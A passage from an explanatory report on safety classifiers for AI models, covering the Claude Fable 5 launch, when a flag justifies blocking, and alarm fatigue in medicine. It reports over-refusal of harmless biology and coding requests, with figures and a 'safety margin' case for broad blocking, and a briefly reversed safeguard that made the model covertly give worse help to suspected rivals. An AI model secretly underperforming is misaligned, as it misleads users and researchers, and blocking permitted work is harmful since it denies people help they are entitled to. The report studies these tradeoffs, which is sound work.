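| 10% | 500 | 15% | |
| 3% | 5,000 | 1.9% | 640 |
| 1% | 22,000 | 0.4% | 8,600 |
| 0.1% | 187,000 | 0.05% | 183,000 |

Lowering the miss rate from 1% to 0.1% catches about one more dangerous exchange a day but adds 165,000 false flags. Disguised attacks score like ordinary traffic, so they would make the last rows worse.

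False flags also affect some users more than others. If 1% of the company's exchanges are about biology and all the false flags occur in those, biologists have 5% of their harmless requests refused and everyone else has none.

### The Claude Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It also gave a small group of security organisations the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 used classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. The classifiers sent these requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls this switch a fallback.

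In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that most biology and chemistry requests would fall back for now. It reported fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure is not a false positive rate, because it counts sessions rather than exchanges and includes correct flags. Fortune (2026) reports that Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, acknowledged that the system would block some harmless requests at first.

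Users immediately complained about false alarms. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) reports that sessions run by Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, switched to the older model on the first message, even when it was only "hello!". The immunologist Derya Unutmaz complained that the word "cancer" triggered the classifier. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that a journalist's question, "What is protein?", also triggered a fallback, though it got a normal answer soon afterwards.

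*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a more systematic test from outside the company. The test gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 120 multiple-choice questions from a public exam collection. Opus 4.8 answered all 120, while Fable 5's classifier blocked 43.

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
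| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The samples are small, and the gap between school biology and virology could arise by chance about one time in ten. But all 15 school biology questions were blocked, which implies a false positive rate of at least 82% on questions like these, with 95% confidence. The overall rate of 36% is much less informative because it depends on how many questions the tester took from each subject.

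An independent evaluation found the same concentration. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8's answers to the refused questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures barely lowered Fable 5's overall index, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%.

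Another safeguard caused more anger than the fallbacks. When a user seemed to be developing a rival to the leading language models, Fable 5 was to give worse help without telling them. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that outside researchers could no longer trust their tests of the model. A hidden false alarm is also worse for users than a visible one, because they may rely on a bad answer and have no reason to rephrase the question or try another model. Anthropic made these interventions visible fallbacks too the next day. Willison (2026) quotes the company's apology for having made "the wrong tradeoff", and argues that Anthropic should have dropped this category of restriction altogether.

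On 12 June, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 because of US export controls, which the government had imposed after Amazon researchers found a way past some of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced the model's return on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often, which affected programmers who had nothing to do with the bypass. According to the company, the bypass had given access only to routine defensive work, and several weaker models could find the same software flaws.

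That announcement also explains why Anthropic accepts false alarms. The company deliberately blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, so that a dangerous request has to look clearly safe to get through. Many jailbreaks then unlock only requests in the margin, not the dangerous ones. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) applied the same argument to biology. Anthropic had found in tests that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that skilled attackers can pass off such work as ordinary research. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Anthropic therefore blocked almost all biology at launch, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users.

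According to the same post, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% after Anthropic rewrote the rules for what its classifier should block, sought expert comment on them, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly went through. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, notes that the earlier blocks had stopped some users' harmless sessions mid-task.

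If the imaginary company removed 85% of its false flags and kept all 97 correct ones, its precision would rise from 1.9% to 11.5%. Anthropic's figure does not establish that its new classifier kept every correct flag. Anthropic says the classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research (research that could be used for good or harm), but gives no detection rate before or after the change. A better classifier could reduce fallbacks by 85% without missing more dangerous requests, but getting the same reduction by loosening the threshold would let more of them through.

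Later releases cut false alarms further. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of that drop came from a policy change that allowed users to search for software vulnerabilities, though not to write attacks that exploit them. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, had 55% fewer blocked requests in early tests, and that Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before.

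### When a flag justifies intervening

Both sides of the Fable 5 dispute were weighing false alarms against misses, and decision theory has a simple rule for doing so. Let p be the probability that an exchange is dangerous, F the cost of blocking a harmless exchange and M the cost of letting a dangerous one through. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and letting the exchange through has an expected cost of p × M. Blocking is therefore better when

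p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the imaginary company should block any exchange with more than about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. A precision of 1.9% can then be acceptable. The company raises 5,000 false flags to catch 97 dangers, so on average its flags are worth raising if a miss is worse than about 52 false alarms.

But the rule applies to each exchange separately, so some flags may not be worth raising even if flags are worthwhile on average. An exchange that barely crosses the threshold is much less likely to be dangerous than a typical flagged one. In the bell-curve example, lowering the miss rate from 3% to 1% is worthwhile only if one miss does more harm than 8,600 false alarms, and lowering it further to 0.1% is worthwhile only if one miss does more harm than 183,000.

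A company that promises a maximum miss rate implicitly makes the same valuation, even if nobody has considered whether the tradeoff is worthwhile. By choosing a maximum of 1% instead of 3%, the imaginary company would accept 8,600 extra false alarms for each extra danger it caught.

### Milder responses

A refusal is only one possible response to a suspicious exchange. A milder response costs a harmless user less, but it may also prevent less of the harm. If it prevents a share s of the harm, the rule becomes

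p > F / (F + s × M)

The table compares five responses, assigning a loss of 1 to refusing a harmless request and a loss of 10,000 to a miss. The numbers are invented, except that the second check uses the judge's error rates from earlier in the report.

| Response | Cost to a harmless user | Share of harm prevented | Better than doing nothing if the chance of danger is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 1 | 100% | 1 in 10,000 |
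| Require verified access | 0.5 | 95% | 1 in 19,000 |
| Answer with a weaker model | 0.2 | 90% | 1 in 45,000 |
| Delay the answer for a review | 0.1 | 50% | 1 in 50,000 |
| Run a second check | 0.01 | 98% | 1 in 980,000 |

The second check has by far the lowest threshold because it affects only the 1% of harmless users whose exchanges the judge wrongly flags. This agrees with how the imaginary company runs its cascade. An exchange that the probe escalates has about a one in 5,000 chance of being dangerous, so the judge should read it. One that the probe clears has about a one in 9.5 million chance, so a second check isn't worthwhile.

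The thresholds in the table compare each response with doing nothing. To choose between two responses, the company compares the extra harm prevented with the extra burden on harmless users. Refusing prevents the remaining 10% of the harm, which a weaker model would allow, but it adds 0.8 to the burden on a harmless user. If a miss counts as 10,000 on the same scale, refusing is better when the chance of danger exceeds about one in 1,250, and the weaker model is better below that.

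Refusals lowered Fable 5's science score from Vals AI by 38 points, but having Opus 4.8 answer the blocked questions as a fallback recovered most of the loss and brought the score to 93.18%. The loss appears to have been larger on harder work. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% for those in which Opus 4.8 took over, though the two groups of tasks may have differed in difficulty.

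The response was also harsher in some products than in others. Developers using Fable 5 through its API got a refusal unless they had turned on the fallback to a weaker model. In the 120-question test, a block returned an error message with no answer, which can halt a larger automated job. The fallback protects people only while the weaker model is too weak to do serious harm, and today's weaker models would have been leading models not long ago.

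Delays are less disruptive for AI agents than in conversations, where a person waiting for an answer notices an extra minute. An agent that is about to delete files or send money can wait while a reviewer checks the action. If the action is irreversible, a short delay may prevent far more than half of the harm.

Verified access lets a company treat the same request differently depending on who sends it. If dangerous requests are ten times rarer among approved biologists than among the public, a flagged request with a 1.9% chance of being dangerous when it comes from the public has about a 0.2% chance when it comes from an approved biologist. Anthropic opened such programmes for security work and the life sciences. At first it offered Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes expanded programmes that organisations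 can apply to join. Students and independent researchers may still find it hard to prove that they have a good reason to ask, and thieves have a reason to target approved accounts.

### When nobody agrees on the cost of a miss

The rule needs a value for M, but nobody has a reliable one for the worst dangers. Suppose that refusing a harmless request costs the user one dollar, and that missing a request for help with a biological weapon could contribute to a disaster costing 10 trillion dollars. The expected cost of a miss then depends on the chance that the disaster follows.

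| Chance that a miss leads to the disaster | Expected cost of a miss | Block if the chance of danger is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a billion | $10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | $10 | 1 in 11 |

In the top row, the imaginary company should shut down its service, because even an exchange cleared by the cascade has about a one in 3.3 million chance of being dangerous. In the bottom row, it should ignore most of its flags. Both extreme conclusions follow from their assumptions, and no experiment can determine which row is closest to the truth.

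M should include only the harm that blocking would prevent. If an attacker can get the same help from another model, a miss adds little harm, which is why Anthropic pointed out that weaker models could find the same flaws as Fable 5. But if every company reasons this way, none has a reason to block anything a competitor allows.

The harm from a false alarm is also hard to estimate. It may be a few seconds of annoyance or a delay to a new medicine. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom, work that a classifier could easily flag as dangerous. False alarms and missed dangers harm different people. Researchers lose time now, while the victims of a weapon could be anyone, so adding the two harms together is partly a moral judgement.

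### What repeated false alarms do to patients

Medical researchers have measured some of the costs of false alarms that AI companies have to guess. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence on women whose mammograms looked suspicious but who did not have cancer. In the United States, the chance of at least one such false alarm over ten years was as follows:

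| Type of mammogram | Screening every year | Screening every two years |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digital mammography | 56% | 38.1% |
| Tomosynthesis | 50% | 35.7% |

If screening rounds were independent, a 56% chance of at least one false alarm over ten annual rounds would mean about an 8% chance in each, which may sound modest to a woman attending once. After ten years of annual screening, 7 to 12% of women have had a biopsy that found no cancer.

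The distress from a false alarm can last for years. *Long-term psychosocial consequences of false-positive screening mammography* (Brodersen and Siersma, 2013) recruited 454 Danish women with abnormal mammograms and, for each, two women with normal results who were screened at the same clinic on the same day. They all answered questionnaires on 12 kinds of psychological and social effect. Three years after doctors had declared them free of cancer, the women with false alarms still reported worse effects of all 12 kinds than the women with normal results, although the difference was statistically clear for only four.

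False alarms can also keep women from returning for screening. In an American analysis of more than 3.5 million screenings, cited by Wang and colleagues, 77% of women returned after a correct normal result, compared with 67% after a false alarm that led doctors to recommend a biopsy, 61% after one that led to a recommendation for an early repeat scan, and 56% after two false alarms in a row. In other population data, attendance dropped by only about 3%, so the size of the effect seems to depend on the programme.

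Women who did not return after a false alarm had about three times the odds of an interval cancer. Part of that difference comes from the comparison itself, because a woman who skips her next scan can learn of a cancer only through symptoms. The women who stayed away may also have differed in other ways. Still, screening can't detect cancer in someone who has stopped attending, so a false alarm that discourages a woman from returning can lead to a missed cancer in the next round.

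In a Japanese trial, for every 1,000 women screened, adding ultrasound to mammography raised the number of cancers found from about three to about five, but also produced 37 more false alarms and 27 more biopsies. That is roughly 20 more false alarms for each extra cancer found, compared with 640 or more for each extra danger caught in the bell-curve example. Breast cancer is about 500 times as common in breast screening as danger is at the imaginary company.

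### Reviewers who seldom find anything

Many companies have a person review what the software flags. The cascade's precision, which is the share of flagged items that are actually dangerous, then becomes the reviewer's base rate, and people search less well when they seldom find anything.

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools among other overlapping objects on a noisy background, a task meant to resemble the X-ray screening of bags. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. They also gave up sooner on pictures without a tool when tools were rare.

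Some of these misses may be response errors. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let searchers correct their previous answer and found that many had noticed the target but responded too fast. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, found that rarity still increased misses across a series of further experiments. They concluded that rarity doesn't change how well people distinguish targets but makes them demand more evidence before saying yes. People therefore miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms, as a classifier does when an engineer raises its threshold.

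This also explains why *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* (Gur, Rockette and colleagues, 2003) found no significant effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy. In the study, 14 readers examined chest X-rays while the share of images with an abnormality varied from 2 to 28%. Accuracy was measured by AUROC, which stays the same when a reader only moves the threshold.

For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The service's radiologists missed 30% of those cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. These six also knew that no patient depended on their answers, which may have made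 them readier to report a cancer, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

All of these experiments used pictures. The effect could be smaller for text, because a reviewer can spend more time on a conversation and see why the software flagged it. But nothing in the mechanism is specific to pictures, and a reviewer who has dismissed 50 harmless flags in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too.

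### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Hospital monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heartbeat, breathing or oxygen level goes outside set limits. For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours, during which 5,070 alarms went off. Of the alarms about patients' condition, 87.1% in intensive care and 99.0% on the ordinary ward needed no action. The ward's alarms therefore had a precision of 1%, close to the imaginary company's 1.9%.

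The researchers then timed the nurses' responses to alarms that sounded while no clinician was in the room. They grouped these alarms by how many needless alarms the same patient's monitor had produced in the previous two hours: fewer than 30, 30 to 79, or 80 or more. Nurses responded more slowly in each successive group, both in intensive care and on the ward. The study was observational, so a heavy workload could have caused both the alarms and the delays.

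A larger study by the same group, *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms in a Children's Hospital* (2017), covered 551 hours and 11,745 alarms, of which only 50 needed action. Nurses took a median of about ten minutes to respond. They were about twice as fast for patients who had already had an alarm that needed action, and took little more than a minute when the alarm signalled a potentially fatal heart rhythm. The nurses were evidently prioritizing alarms by how likely each was to matter. This is sensible if the hospital can't reduce the number of alarms, but it leaves a patient with an unexpected emergency waiting.

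On-screen warnings also lose their effect. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary-care clinicians. The likelihood of a clinician accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder during a patient's visit.

Laboratory experiments give clearer evidence that unreliability itself is a cause, because the researcher controls how often the alarms are true. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75% of the time interrupted students during a demanding task. About 90% of the students responded roughly as often as the alarms were true. Someone who did the same at a precision of 1.9% would ignore about 98% of the flags. A paid reviewer with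 no other task would surely do better, but an employee who handles flags alongside other work might not.

### How more flags can mean more misses

When a person makes the final decision, the cascade's miss rate is

M = 1 − D × r

where D is the share of dangerous exchanges that the software flags and r is the share of those that the reviewer recognises. Lowering the software's threshold raises D, but it also lowers precision, which can lower r.

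The next table applies the miss rates that Wolfe and colleagues measured in 2005 to three possible settings at the imaginary company. The detection rates and false flags are invented to match the experiment's three levels of rarity.

| Dangerous exchanges flagged, out of 100 | False flags per day | Precision | Reviewer's miss rate | Dangerous exchanges stopped | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
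| 85 | 85 | 50% | 7% | 79 | 21% |
| 90 | 810 | 10% | 16% | 76 | 24% |
| 97 | 9,603 | 1% | 30% | 68 | 32% |

The system as a whole misses the most dangers in the bottom row, even though the software there misses the fewest. To make up for a reviewer whose detection rate falls from 93% to 70%, the software would have to catch a third more dangers, which is impossible if it already catches 85%. A guarantee that covers only the software's miss rate would still look best in the bottom row.

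There may also be more flags than staff have time to read. At one minute each, 5,097 flags take 85 hours to review, or almost 11 people working an eight-hour day. If the company has staff for only 1,000 flags and they choose at random, they reach about 19 of the 97 dangerous exchanges. If the unread exchanges are allowed through, the miss rate is 81% even if reviewers make no mistakes. Reviewing the highest-scoring flags first would help, except against attackers whose requests score just above the threshold.

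Instead, the company can keep flagged items blocked until a reviewer reads them, so a backlog delays harmless users but releases nothing dangerous. Reviewers' mistakes then matter only when they release something they should have kept blocked. Practice with feedback, which Epping and Caplin also recommend, could reduce those mistakes. In 2007 experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, short practice periods with frequent targets and full feedback kept searchers alert during long stretches when targets were rare.
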